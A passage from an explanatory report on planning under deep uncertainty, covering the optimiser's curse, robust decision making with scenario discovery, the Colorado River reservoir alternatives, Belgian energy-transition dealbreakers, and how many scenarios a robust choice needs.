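| Plans compared, all with a true saving of 100 | Average estimate for the chosen plan | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 117 | 17 |
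| 10 | 131 | 31 |
| 34 | 142 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 65 |

The disappointment is smaller if the estimates share part of their error, because a shared error raises or lowers them all together. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the figures in the last column halve. AEMO's 34 candidate plans all went through the same models, so the estimates probably share much of their error, which reduces the curse.

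In the table, the utility loses nothing by its choice, since all the plans are equally good. It only expects too much. The curse can also lead to a worse choice if some estimates are less certain than others. Suppose plan A uses familiar technology and has an estimated saving of 115, with an error of 10. Plan B uses new technology and has an estimated saving of 125, with an error of 40. Experience with similar plans shows that true savings average 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards that average, and to pull the less certain ones further. If m is the average, τ the standard deviation of true savings and σ the error of the estimate, the corrected estimate is

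m + (estimate − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

For plan A this gives 100 + 15 × 0.8 = 112, and for plan B 100 + 25 × 0.2 = 105, so plan B now ranks below plan A despite its higher raw estimate.

The remedy requires a value for τ, and under deep uncertainty people may not agree on one. Here they don't need to agree exactly, because plan A comes out ahead for any τ below about 46. Someone who thinks true savings vary by 10 and someone who thinks they vary by 40 would both choose it. If they can't agree on what counts as a similar plan, the formula won't settle which plan to choose.

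### Optimised portfolios against equal shares

Harry Markowitz introduced investors' standard method for optimising in 1952. It uses the expected return of each asset, how much each return varies and how the returns move together to find the mix with the best balance of return and risk. With 25 assets the method needs 350 estimates (25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances), while putting an equal share of the money into each asset needs none.

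Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the two approaches in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009). They tested 14 versions of the optimised portfolio on seven sets of historical returns. For each month, they estimated the inputs from the preceding five or ten years, chose the weights, and recorded what the portfolio earned in the following month. They then moved the window forward a month and repeated the process. Energy planning lacks this kind of test, in which each optimal plan is scored against what actually happened.

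None of the 14 versions consistently beat equal shares on return for the risk taken. DeMiguel and his co-authors also calculated, with figures typical of US stocks, how much data the basic optimised portfolio would need to beat equal shares. It would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

The loss comes from errors in the estimated returns, as a small example shows. Suppose two unrelated stocks each earn 0.5% a month more than a safe investment, with a standard deviation of 5%. Ten years of data leave a typical error of 5% / √120 ≈ 0.46% in each average, nearly as large as the average itself. An investor might easily estimate 1.0% for one stock and 0.1% for the other. The optimal portfolio for those estimates puts 91% of the money into the first stock. The investor expects a return of 0.20 per unit of risk but gets 0.11, while splitting the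 money equally would have earned 0.14. The optimal portfolio therefore loses most of the benefit of holding two stocks.

Other researchers have disputed how much optimisation is to blame for this. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the problem was estimating expected returns from only a few recent years. When they used longer records, or even simple but plausible guesses, their optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek objected in *It's All in the Timing* (2012) that the test concentrated on portfolios with large estimation errors and extreme trading. Their own optimised rules, designed to trade less, beat equal shares even after high trading costs. In *Markowitz Meets Talmud* (2011), Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou combined optimised portfolios with equal shares. The combinations improved on the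 optimised portfolios and beat equal shares in most of their tests.

The original study and the replies to it both found that an optimiser does badly when its estimates are noisy and nothing restrains it. They differ on whether sensible inputs are easy to find. Investors at least have a century of returns to draw on, whereas a grid planner has no comparable record for the cost of hydrogen in 2045. Planners also have no obvious equivalent of equal shares, because they either build a power line or don't. The portfolio result is therefore good evidence of what estimation error does to an optimal choice, but it does not give planners a simple rule to use instead.

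### Keeping only the best model

Choosing one model out of several is an optimisation, so the curse applies to it too. Suppose ten energy models all have a typical error of 20%, and a hindcast estimates each one's error, typically missing by 3 percentage points in either direction. The best-scoring model will appear to have an error of about 15%. A planner who keeps only that model will expect more accuracy than it has and will have discarded nine models that were just as good. A longer hindcast would reduce this mistake but would not remove the forecast trap, because model 2 in the invented fishery really does forecast better than model 1.

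How much the planner loses by discarding a model depends on whether that model would have changed the decision. If the fishery manager keeps both models and believes them equally, a stock of 6 and a stock of 8 have the same expected growth, 3.75 a year. Trying the larger stock would then mean giving up 2 units of catch once, with no further loss on average, and would reveal the true growth of 6. A manager who has kept only the better forecaster sees no reason to try the larger stock.

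Boettiger's experiment shows that adding models is not enough. With 42 models, the manager lost less than with two but still gave more and more weight to those that forecast well, and so ended up with too few fish. A planner who can use only a few models should therefore choose ones that lead to different plans, even if some did worse in a hindcast. Before dropping a model, the planner can find the best plan under each model and test it in every model, which takes nine runs for three models. If one plan does nearly as well as the best plan in all three, it hardly matters which model the planner keeps. If a plan fails badly in one model, a poor hindcast is not a good enough reason to ignore that model.

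This check cannot reveal an error that all the models share. In the fishery, both candidate models predict too little growth at a stock of 8. Each model's plan comes out 0.5 a year worse than the other's when run through the other model, but in reality the larger stock is better by 1 a year.

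## How do robust methods choose without a forecast?

A planner who distrusts the forecast can reverse predict-then-act by starting with the plans and looking for the futures in which each one fails. People who disagree about how likely a severe drought is can often still agree on which plan would fail in one.

*Robust decision making* (RDM) turns this idea into a procedure. It grew out of arguments at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that was building detailed simulations of military campaigns in the early 1980s. When a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, everyone knew which forces each side had, and the voyage would take two months. Sceptics at RAND therefore challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics asked what use that insight was. Analysts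 using RDM answer this question by using a model to compare plans under many assumptions, which they can do even if nobody knows which assumption is right. Such a model might have helped the British choose ships that could cope with better anti-ship missiles than they expected.

### The steps, with the toy utility

The parties first agree on the uncertainties they can't control, the options, the model, and the measures of success. For the toy utility, demand and the cost of a unit of shortage (*p*) are uncertain. The options are to build 60, 100 or 140. The model is the cost formula, and the measure of success is whether the bill stays within the 150 that the owners can bear.

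The analysts then run every option through every scenario. Suppose they spread demand evenly from 60 to 160 and *p* evenly from 2 to 6, and let the two vary independently. Building 60 breaks the limit in 75% of the scenarios, building 100 in 46% and building 140 in 17%.

The next step is *scenario discovery*, an automated search for a short description of the scenarios in which an option fails. A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), starts with all the scenarios and trims a thin slice off the range of one uncertain input. It picks the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining scenarios, then repeats. The analyst chooses a stopping point where the remaining region, or box, is easy to describe and still holds most of the failures. For building 100, the box "demand above 115" holds 94% of the failures, and 97% of the scenarios inside it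 are failures. The parties can therefore discuss whether building 100 will break the limit without arguing about *p*.

Storyline scenarios, such as AEMO's three, are an input to the analysis. Scenario discovery instead produces a few scenarios at the end, from thousands of runs, and each scenario describes a weakness of a particular plan. This eases one problem with large ensembles, which is that people can follow only a few scenarios.

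The parties then compare the trade-offs. Building 140 fails less often than building 100 but costs 40 more whenever demand is 100 or lower. They can use probabilities at this point, usually as a threshold, such as the 25% chance of high demand above which the three-scenario version favoured building 140.

Finally, the parties revise the options and run them again. A common revision is an *adaptive plan*, which sets an action to take now, a signal to watch for and an action to take if the signal appears. Suppose the utility builds 100 units now, spends another 5 on land and permits, and adds 40 units at a cost of 40 if demand passes 105. With demands of 60, 100 and 140, this plan costs 105, 105 and 145. The average cost is 118, compared with 140 for building 140 units at once, and the largest regret falls from 80 to 45.

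The signal has to come early enough to keep the adaptive plan within the limit. If the extra units miss the first quarter of the high-demand period, and the shortage builds up evenly, the cost in that scenario rises from 145 to 185, which is over the limit. On average, the adaptive plan still costs less than building 140 as long as the extra units miss less than about 40% of the period.

RDM can start with whatever plans the parties bring. *Many-objective robust decision making* generates plans with a search. The planner lists several objectives, such as cost, reliability and emissions, without weighting them. An evolutionary algorithm creates random plans, scores them in the model, keeps those that no other plan dominates, combines and alters the survivors, and repeats this many times. The analysts then run the surviving plans through the full set of scenarios. If the search itself uses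 only one scenario, it can miss a plan that is second-best in every scenario, such as the power plant that cost 4 whether gas was cheap or expensive. Searching over several contrasting scenarios reduces that risk but takes more computing.

### Five plans for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. Its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, have shrunk in a drought that began in 2000, and the main rules for running them expire in 2026. In January 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates the dams, compared possible replacements for these rules. According to its *Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), research since 2004 had brought only limited improvement in predicting the river's flow, and earlier projections based on probabilities had failed to convey the real risks.

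The bureau tested five options, which it calls alternatives. The table gives volumes in millions of acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). The Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada) normally share 7.5 million. The cuts include assumed reductions for Mexico.

| Option | Where it came from | Largest planned cut | Release from Lake Powell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | Required by law, resembles the rules before 2007 | 0.6 | Usually 8.23 |
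| Basic Coordination | The bureau, for use if nobody reaches a new agreement | 1.48 | 7.0–9.5 |
| Enhanced Coordination | Ideas from tribes and federal agencies | 3.0 | 4.7–10.8 |
| Maximum Flexibility | A proposal from conservation groups | 4.0 | 5.0–11.0 |
| Supply Driven | Ideas from the states' proposals | 2.1 | 4.7–12.0 |

Each option is a rule that responds to conditions. Under Enhanced Coordination, for example, cuts start at 1.3 million acre-feet when the two reservoirs together are 60% full and rise linearly to 3.0 million at 30%. The bureau also opened a public website where people could design and test their own rules. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies. The site strongly influenced the design of Maximum Flexibility.

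The ensemble has 1,200 scenarios, combining 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), 200 of the sequences came from three complete collections. One replays the flows of 1988 to 2023, another uses climate model projections, and the third combines a continuing decline with larger swings from year to year. The bureau chose the other 200 to fill gaps, taking 50 from a collection based on a sixteenth-century drought and 150 from climate projections rearranged to follow ancient patterns of wet and dry years. The selection algorithm repeatedly added the sequence that differed most from those already chosen, judged by 13 statistics such as flow over the driest ten years. Average flows in the final set range from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year.

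### What the analysis of the river found

The Bureau of Reclamation defined *robustness* as the share of scenarios in which an option meets a goal, which is a form of satisficing. In its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix on the method, every goal has a quantity, a threshold, a direction and a frequency. One goal is that the monthly level of Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet in 100% of months. That is ten feet above the level at which Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity. With outside experts, the bureau carried out more than 100 analyses of robustness and vulnerability across 17 subjects, from fish to air quality. The table shows five of the results. The two figures in each Supply Driven range come from two ways of sharing the cuts among users.

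| Goal | No Action | Basic Coordination | Enhanced Coordination | Maximum Flexibility | Supply Driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Powell always above 3,500 feet | 20% | 25% | 82% | 87% | 24% |
| Lake Mead always above 975 feet | 25% | 58% | 75% | 79% | 71–80% |
| No forced cuts because Lake Mead is nearly empty | 30% | 62% | 84% | 91% | 76–85% |
| Releases too gentle to erode sand in 90% of months | 10% | 28% | 59% | 20% | 8% |
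| Salt below Hoover Dam within the limit every year | 77% | 83% | 80% | 86% | 91–92% |

Maximum Flexibility ranks first for protecting Lake Powell but third for sand, while Supply Driven ranks last for sand and first for salt. Robustness rankings therefore depend on the goal, and somebody has to decide how much sandbanks matter compared with electricity.

The bureau then used PRIM to find which flows cause failure. It tested 15 flow statistics one at a time so that each result would be a single number people could compare with the past. The next table gives the average yearly flow, in millions of acre-feet, at or below which a reservoir is likely to fall under its threshold at least once.

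| Option | Lake Powell, 2027–2046 | Lake Powell, 2027–2031, starting low | Lake Mead, 2027–2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 18.6 | 12.9 | 15.8 |
| Basic Coordination | 13.1 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 9.7 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Maximum Flexibility | 9.0 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| Supply Driven | 13.9 | 11.3 | 10.5–11.3 |

The river averaged 12.7 million acre-feet over the 20 years to 2025 and 11.1 million over the last five. If the coming years are similar, Lake Powell will probably fall below 3,500 feet under Basic Coordination and Supply Driven, but not under Enhanced Coordination or Maximum Flexibility. Drawing this conclusion does not require a probability for any scenario. The thresholds are approximate, because the bureau set each one so that about 90% of the scenarios on the safe side meet the goal, and some on the dry side may meet it too.

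Protecting the reservoirs means taking less water out of them. If the river averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year, the typical planned cut is 2.9 to 3.0 million under the two protective options and 1.5 million under Basic Coordination. No Action plans to cut only 0.6 million, but a nearly empty Lake Mead then forces a further 1.7 million. The options also divide the cuts differently among the states. In those dry futures, California typically loses nothing under Basic Coordination and about a third of its share under Enhanced Coordination, while Arizona loses about a third under Enhanced Coordination and 58% under Maximum Flexibility. The Bureau of Reclamation recommended none of the five options because the states and other parties had not reached a consensus.

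### From five rules to an adaptive framework

The parties still had no long-term agreement in July 2026, so the Bureau of Reclamation added a sixth option in its *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) and preferred it to the others. This option is a ten-year framework that limits later decisions without fixing them. Officials are to write operating rules for about two years at a time. Planned cuts to the three Lower Basin states can reach 3.0 million acre-feet, and releases from Lake Powell can range from 5.0 to 12.0 million acre-feet. If forecasts put Lake Powell below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, the government must consult the parties on further action.

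The Interior Department (2026), which oversees the bureau, adopted the framework on 21 August, along with rules for 2027 and 2028. Both reservoirs reached record lows that month, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026). *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts* (Bolster, 2026) reports that the plan reduces supplies to Arizona, California and Nevada but leaves cuts in the upstream states voluntary.

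The framework has signals like those of an adaptive plan, but some of them lead only to talks. In the toy example, the utility knows it will add 40 units when demand passes 105. Under the framework, a forecast of 3,490 feet for Lake Powell requires officials to consult, and they may disagree about what to do. The framework is also harder to test in advance because nobody has written the rules for 2029 and later. The Bureau of Reclamation modelled a representative version of them, and its results depend on how accurate that guess is.

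### Surprises in Belgium's energy transition

The Colorado analysis starts from a rich record of river flows, but planners have hardly any record of other uncertainties, such as a public revolt against solar farms or the sudden loss of a fuel supplier. *Identifying Dealbreakers and Robust Policies for the Energy Transition Amid Unexpected Events* (Coppitters, Wiest and colleagues, 2025) tests Belgium's route to its 2050 climate targets against such surprises. Each scenario sets 47 parameters, including cuts in imports, rising demand, local resistance to wind or solar power, and technologies that never become available. About 10³⁵ combinations are possible, but the team found that a few hundred well-spread ones were enough for its cost curves.

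In the first stage, the model had complete information about each scenario from the start. If it still couldn't meet the emission limits at an acceptable cost, no plan within the model could. A decision tree then sorted the failures into three *dealbreakers*. The transition fails if Belgium cannot import any electrofuels (fuels made with electricity, such as ammonia) in 2050, if low electrofuel imports in 2050 coincide with much higher energy demand, or if imports stop by 2045 after Belgium has given up nuclear power and demand has risen sharply.

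In the second stage, the team removed the scenarios in which every plan failed and stopped giving the model information about future conditions. It fixed the investments up to 2030 in one of five ways and let the model make the later decisions in five-year steps. The plan could therefore adapt, unlike the fixed schedules for Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.

| Policy up to 2030 | Share of survivable scenarios it handles | Total cost if nothing unexpected happens |
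|---|---|---|
| Build renewables as fast as possible | 93% | €992 billion |
| Follow the model's own choice | 71% | €933 billion |
| Delay renewables | 65% | €939 billion |
| Invest early in hydrogen | 49% | Above €933 billion |
| Close nuclear plants by 2030 | 42% | – |

The model's plan builds solar power at a moderate pace, so it is vulnerable if the public later turns against new solar farms. A country that builds them early has already finished by then. Its remaining weak points are rising demand and the loss of electrofuel imports.

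### Two measures, two rankings

Among the first three policies in the Belgian table, building renewables quickly handles the most scenarios but costs the most if nothing goes wrong. The policy the model chose is the cheapest in that case and in futures with mild surprises. Building renewables quickly instead would cost €59 billion more, about 6%, and cover another 22% of the scenarios. The table doesn't show whether a minister should pay that much for the extra coverage.

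The ranking of options can also depend on the robustness measure. A pass-or-fail count treats a reservoir that drops one foot below its limit for a month the same as one that stays empty for ten years. A measure based on the average shortage or on the worst tenth of scenarios would distinguish them. Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin*, examined rules for cutting deliveries from Lake Mead. They found that choosing a rule by fixed requirements and a single type of measure, as earlier studies had done, led to severe shortages that the people choosing would not have expected. They advise calculating many measures, showing people what each one means, and only then asking which matter.

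The Bureau of Reclamation helped fund this research but still used the pass-or-fail count in its own analysis. It explained that experts could set a suitable goal for each subject and that the count connects directly to the search for conditions that cause failure. The results then depend heavily on which goals are chosen. For example, the table of results for the river has no goal for limiting planned cuts. If it had a goal of keeping them to at most 1.5 million acre-feet, No Action and Basic Coordination would meet it in every scenario, while Enhanced Coordination would miss it whenever the two reservoirs fell below about 56% of capacity.

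### Probabilities hidden in the scenarios

Critics can object that these methods use probabilities implicitly. Saying that an option succeeds in 82% of scenarios gives every scenario the same weight, so whoever chooses the scenarios chooses the weights. The Bureau of Reclamation removed 996 very wet sequences from one collection, in effect giving them a probability of zero, because it considered their high flows dubious and did not want them to make the whole set wetter.

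The Belgian study, by contrast, uses harsh scenarios. It spreads the severity of each kind of surprise evenly from 0% to 100% of its maximum, so the typical scenario has every kind at about half strength. Electrofuel imports stop completely in 2050 in about one scenario in six. The 93% therefore measures performance under very hard conditions and is a poor guide to the chance of success.

Defenders of these methods can reply that the ranking is often more reliable than the percentages. If option B succeeds in every scenario where option A does, no set of weights can put A ahead of B. This is probably close to true for Lake Powell, where Enhanced Coordination succeeds with average flows as low as 9.7 million acre-feet and Supply Driven only with flows above 13.9 million. A planner who kept only the wetter scenarios would raise Supply Driven's score from 24% to around 90%, but would not move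 it above Enhanced Coordination. The reply is much weaker for Lake Mead, where Supply Driven with shared cuts scores 80% and Maximum Flexibility 79%, so a slightly different set of sequences could reverse their order. Planners could find out which rankings are fragile, without new model runs, by following Dent and colleagues' advice to state the weights and vary them.

### The price of caution

A plan that passes tests in hundreds of bad futures may be a poor plan for an ordinary one. Belgium's extra €59 billion buys nothing if no surprises come. To see what would justify it, suppose that the country pays the extra sum in every future and that surprises like those in the study have an even chance of happening. If the faster policy then prevents failure in 22% of the cases, it is worthwhile only if failure is at least €536 billion worse than success, since

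0.5 × 0.22 × 536 ≈ 59.

That is more than half the cost of the whole transition. The figure would be even higher if the surprises were milder than those in the study. The calculation leaves out the severe scenarios that both policies survive, where the faster one may be cheaper, so it probably overstates the cost of caution somewhat.

Robust methods don't have to favour caution. Coppitters and colleagues count a transition as failed if it costs too much, so a plan can't pass by overspending. A regret measure also penalises excess capacity. The toy utility, for example, has a regret of 80 for building 140. Adaptive plans do even more to avoid overspending, because the planner pays for most of the protection only when the signal appears. This works less well when the protection, such as a dam that needs five years, takes longer to build than the danger takes to arrive.

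### When no plan passes every test

Another objection is that a plan robust to everything may not exist. In 2025, a critic of AI 2027, a detailed forecast of very fast progress in artificial intelligence, warned people against basing life decisions on it. The critic advised plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and would not backfire if the forecast proved badly wrong. One reply was that people who work on AI policy may have no such plan. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years might join a state government now, while someone who expects it in thirty years might first build up expertise, and a compromise could be poor in both cases. Part of the reply was that doing nothing is also a bet. Acting early and being wrong could damage a career, but waiting and being wrong could mean failing to prevent mass unemployment or worse.

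Even when one error does more harm than the other, choosing well requires some idea of the odds. If acting early in error does 10 units of harm and waiting in error does 100, acting early is better on average once the chance of fast progress exceeds 10/110, or about 9%. Another participant similarly argued that people can hardly follow the advice to be robust without at least a vague idea of how likely the outcomes are. The reply also conceded that overreacting might be the more harmful error in policy work. The two sides were closer than they seemed on personal decisions, because the reply defended steps such as saving more or postponing a house purchase on the grounds that they do no lasting harm if the forecast is wrong.

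When no option passes, the analysis can still show what would have to change. In Belgium, the risk of failure becomes small once the country can import about 110 terawatt-hours of electrofuels in 2050, 40% of the expected amount. Coppitters and colleagues therefore recommend long-term contracts with exporting countries and a wider choice of suppliers. The Colorado River states have no similar way to make up for a lack of snow. If the river averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year, Lake Mead is below 975 feet in more than half of all months even under the two most protective options. The states would then have to accept either deeper cuts than the draft considered or a lower lake.

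## How many scenarios does a robust choice need?

The Colorado River analysis used 1,200 scenarios, while AEMO planned Australia's main grid with three. According to *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020), water planners who write scenarios as stories about the future generally use three to nine, and those who sample combinations of inputs use about 100 to 15,000. The number a planner needs depends on whether the runs are meant to estimate an average, rank plans, find plans worth ranking or rule out a rare failure.

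### Estimating averages for the German power system

Frey, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of exploring a large scenario space for future energy systems*, ran more than 11,000 scenarios of Germany's power system in 2030. For each scenario, one model chose the cheapest mix of power stations and storage, and another simulated companies pursuing their own profit in the electricity market. The team varied 80 inputs, such as fuel prices, building costs and demand, within ranges from about 50 publications, and drew one of 24 historical weather years for each scenario. Experts scored how strongly the inputs move together, from −3 to +3, so that no scenario would combine the cheapest oil with the most expensive gas.

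They judged the results by seven indicators: system cost, greenhouse gas emissions, electricity price, land use, water use, mineral and metal use, and the largest power shortfall. To find out how many runs were enough, they used the averages from their largest set, 3,000 scenarios, as a benchmark. They then drew random samples of 100 to 2,900 scenarios from that set, 100 times at each size, and compared the sample averages with the benchmark.

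With 100 runs, most of the averages were within 5% of the benchmark. Land use needed about 400 runs to get that close. The largest shortfall needed about 1,000, and samples of 400 runs still understated it by about 9%. Frey and colleagues conclude that a study needs well over 100 scenarios, and that 400 might just be enough if computing time is scarce. Fewer may be enough for a study with a limited scope.

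The indicators differ because some vary much more than others. The typical error of an average over N random runs is the standard deviation divided by √N. Across all the scenarios, emissions had a standard deviation of 48.3% of their average, and land use 124.2%. For a typical error of 5%, the planner therefore needs

(48.3 / 5)² ≈ 93 runs for emissions and (124.2 / 5)² ≈ 617 for land use.

These numbers roughly match the test. A planner can do the same calculation after a pilot of 50 runs, but a pilot is unreliable for quantities like the power shortfall, which is very large in only a few scenarios.

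The benchmark of 3,000 runs has sampling error, and a sample of 2,900 is bound to agree with the set it was drawn from. The test also measures how well a sample estimates the average of many cheapest systems, each designed for a known future. It doesn't show how many scenarios a planner needs to choose one system for all those futures.

Frey and colleagues also changed five of their own modelling choices, and some of these mattered more than the number of runs. When they drew the inputs from bell-shaped distributions instead of treating every value in a range as equally likely, the average system cost fell by about 25%, mainly because average demand fell from 716 to 636 terawatt-hours. Using only one weather year, 2018, instead of 24 changed all seven indicators significantly. That year was unusually sunny, so the model built too little solar and wind power for other years.

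A more detailed map of the grid made a significant difference only to system cost. Running 1,300 scenarios took about 280,000 core-hours on the medium-sized map and 13.7 million on the full map, nearly 50 times as many. Unless system cost is the main question, a planner with a fixed amount of computing time would therefore do better to run many scenarios on a coarser map. About 20% of the runs on the full map crashed, for reasons the team could not fully explain, so the results may leave out some combinations of inputs.

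### Ranking plans

Ranking plans doesn't require accurate averages if the errors affect all the plans alike. Bonham tested this in his dissertation, *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2023), on 463 rules for cutting deliveries from Lake Mead. He ranked the rules by their results in 500 scenarios of river flow, demand and starting reservoir levels. He then repeated the ranking with 30 subsets at each of nine sizes, from 50 to 450 scenarios. An algorithm chose each subset so that every input kept roughly the same range and distribution as in the full set.

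Bonham compared the rankings with *Kendall's tau*. It takes every pair of rules and checks whether the small set puts them in the same order as the full set:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs,

with an adjustment for ties. He counted a ranking as accurate if τ was at least 0.975, which means, ignoring ties, that the small set reverses about one pair in 80. In his example at that level, the subset identified the same ten best rules as the full set and misplaced them by three positions at most.

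The table shows how many scenarios practically all 30 subsets needed to reach 0.975.

| What the rule is judged on | Share of scenarios that meet a requirement | Regret exceeded in 10% of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Share of months with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet | 250 | 400 |
| Longest run of years with cuts | 300 | 400 |
| Largest cut in any year | 50 | More than 450 |

The 50 in the last row is misleading. Many of the rules never cut more than the 1.375 million acre-feet allowed, so they pass in every scenario and tie for first place. Any sample therefore gives the same ranking, but the ranking doesn't help anyone choose.

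Regret needs more scenarios because it depends on the worst outcomes. With 50 scenarios, the 90th-percentile regret depends on about five of them. For the largest yearly cut, τ ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 depending on which scenarios were in the subset, and it differed even between subsets of the same size. Bonham advises against ranking rules by the largest yearly cut alone.

He also found a way to judge a set of scenarios before running the model. Each scenario is a point in a space with one dimension for each input. The analyst joins all the points by the shortest network of lines and calculates the average line length, which is small when the points cover the space densely. This average explained 77% to 91% of the variation in ranking accuracy for five of the six measures, but only 27% for regret over the largest cut. Nobody yet knows whether the same relationship holds for other rivers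 or for much larger sets.

An earlier robustness analysis of the Colorado River took two months of continuous computing, so using fewer scenarios would save a lot of time. Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023) suggest that smaller sets could make it easier to analyse the river's new rules. But their test compares subsets with the full set of 500 scenarios, so it can't show whether 500 were enough. Part of the agreement is also automatic, because a subset of 450 contains nine tenths of the full set.

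### When the scores change but the order does not

McPhail and colleagues compared sets of scenarios built in different ways. They used the *lake problem*, a standard test case in which a town decides how much phosphorus to release into a lake each year for 100 years. Releasing more earns more money, but above a certain level the pollution can become irreversible. They evaluated 4,611 release plans with 11 robustness measures on 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios. Some sets clustered around four contrasting futures, like the emissions pathways used in climate studies. Others ran in a line from the best conditions to the worst, and the rest spread evenly over all possible conditions.

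A plan's robustness score often differed by more than 10% between different kinds of scenario sets, but the ranking of the plans hardly changed for most robustness measures. Varying the number of scenarios from 20 to 100 had little effect on the ranking and usually little on the scores.

The toy utility with *p* = 4 shows how this can happen. With demands of 60, 100 and 140, the average costs of building 60, 100 and 140 are 220, 153 and 140. With demands of 100, 140 and 180, the costs rise to 380, 260 and 193, but the order is the same. With demands of 60, 80 and 100, the costs are 140, 100 and 140, so building 100 is cheapest. The ranking stays the same under a new set of scenarios only if the new set doesn't move too much weight across a break-even point.

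This may be why McPhail and colleagues found stable rankings while Quinn and colleagues, working on the upper Colorado, did not. The lake sets all came from the same ranges of inputs, whereas Quinn and colleagues changed both the ranges and the correlations. McPhail and colleagues expect their specific results to apply only to the lake, and they cite a 2012 study of airport planning in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of demand but lost when the range was wide. On this evidence, 20 scenarios can rank plans about as well as 100 drawn from the same range, but if that range is too narrow, even 100 may put the wrong plan first.

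Even in the lake problem, rankings changed more for measures that describe the shape of the distribution of results, such as whether it leans towards good or bad outcomes. They also changed when plans were ranked by their best result in any scenario, because nearly all the plans keep the lake clean in some future and therefore tie.

### Searching for plans under four scenarios instead of one

A ranking can include only plans that somebody has found. Many-objective robust decision making originally ran its evolutionary search for plans under a single reference scenario. In *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, Eker and Kwakkel (2018) searched under four more scenarios to see whether this produced more robust plans for the lake.

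They selected the four in stages:

1. They ran five random release plans through 500 scenarios each, which gave 2,500 results for four outcomes: peak pollution, income, the share of years with a clean lake, and how often the town had to change its releases sharply.
2. They kept the 206 results that were in the worse half for all four outcomes.
3. From these they chose the four that differed most from each other. They scored every possible group of four, about 72 million groups, by adding half the average distance between the results in the group to half the smallest distance.

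They then ran a search under each of the four scenarios and under the reference scenario, and kept the plans that met the pollution limit in more than 80% of years. The search under the reference scenario found 13 such plans, and the other four searches found 37. In tests on 1,000 new scenarios, many of the 37 were more robust than the 13 on every outcome except peak pollution. The 37 plans also offered a wider choice of compromises.

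Eker and Kwakkel then repeated the work with four scenarios drawn at random, which yielded 53 plans. Each set of scenarios produced one plan that was in the better half on all four outcomes when they judged robustness by average and spread, and two when they judged it by maximum regret. The four chosen scenarios were hardly better than the four random ones, although a larger share of the plans from the chosen set did well. The benefit came mainly from searching under more than one scenario. Because Eker and Kwakkel tried only one random set, they can't tell whether another would have done worse.

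Searching under a few scenarios also takes little computation. Each search evaluated 10,000 plans, so all five needed 50,000 evaluations. A single search that tested every plan on 500 scenarios would have needed five million.

### Reducing a large set

*Scenario reduction* replaces a large set of scenarios with a small one that should lead to nearly the same decision. Many methods use only the scenarios themselves, for example by grouping similar ones and keeping one from each group.

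Frey and colleagues decided against reducing their scenario set. They wanted to remove 80% of the scenarios and keep 80% of the information, but found that the reduced set would contain only 10% of it. A weather year consists of thousands of hourly values, while a fuel price is a single number, so a method that compares all the values groups scenarios almost entirely by weather. It merges scenarios with the same weather year and loses the differences in cost between them.

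Other methods also account for the planner's options. Suppose a company with five scenarios must build either plant A or plant B and wants the lowest worst-case cost.

| Scenario | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 |

The scenarios the company needs depend on the options it has. A method that drops a scenario only when another is at least as bad for both plants keeps all five. But if the company has to pick one plant, only scenarios 1 and 5 matter, because each plant's cost is highest in one of them. The company builds B, which costs at most 9. If it could build half of each plant instead, the worst cost would be 7, in scenarios 2 and 3.

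Fairbrother, Goerigk and Khosravi (2024), in *Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction and Scenario Approximation for Robust Optimization*, turned this idea into formal tests. One of their examples also needs five scenarios if the method ignores the possible decisions and two if it considers them. In their experiments, considering the decisions gave better reduced sets than earlier methods or simple grouping. They also prove that finding the smallest sufficient subset is computationally hard (NP-hard), so reduction may use up some of the time it is meant to save.

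*Learning Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Robust Optimization with Discrete Uncertainty* (2026) extends the idea to planners who commit to something now and adjust after they see which scenario occurs. Its method, PRISE, builds the small set one scenario at a time. At each step, it tries adding each remaining scenario, finds the best plan for the enlarged set and records the worst-case cost. It keeps the scenario that raises this cost the most, and stops when further additions barely raise it. With 2% to 8% of the scenarios, the worst-case cost came within 1% of the full set's. Methods based only on the scenarios themselves needed two to seven times as many.

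PRISE has to solve the planning problem once for every remaining scenario at every step. A neural network trained to imitate its choices was 7 to 200 times faster. Both versions treat the full set as correct, so any omission or exaggeration in it carries over to the scenarios they select.

### Adding the scenarios that break the plan

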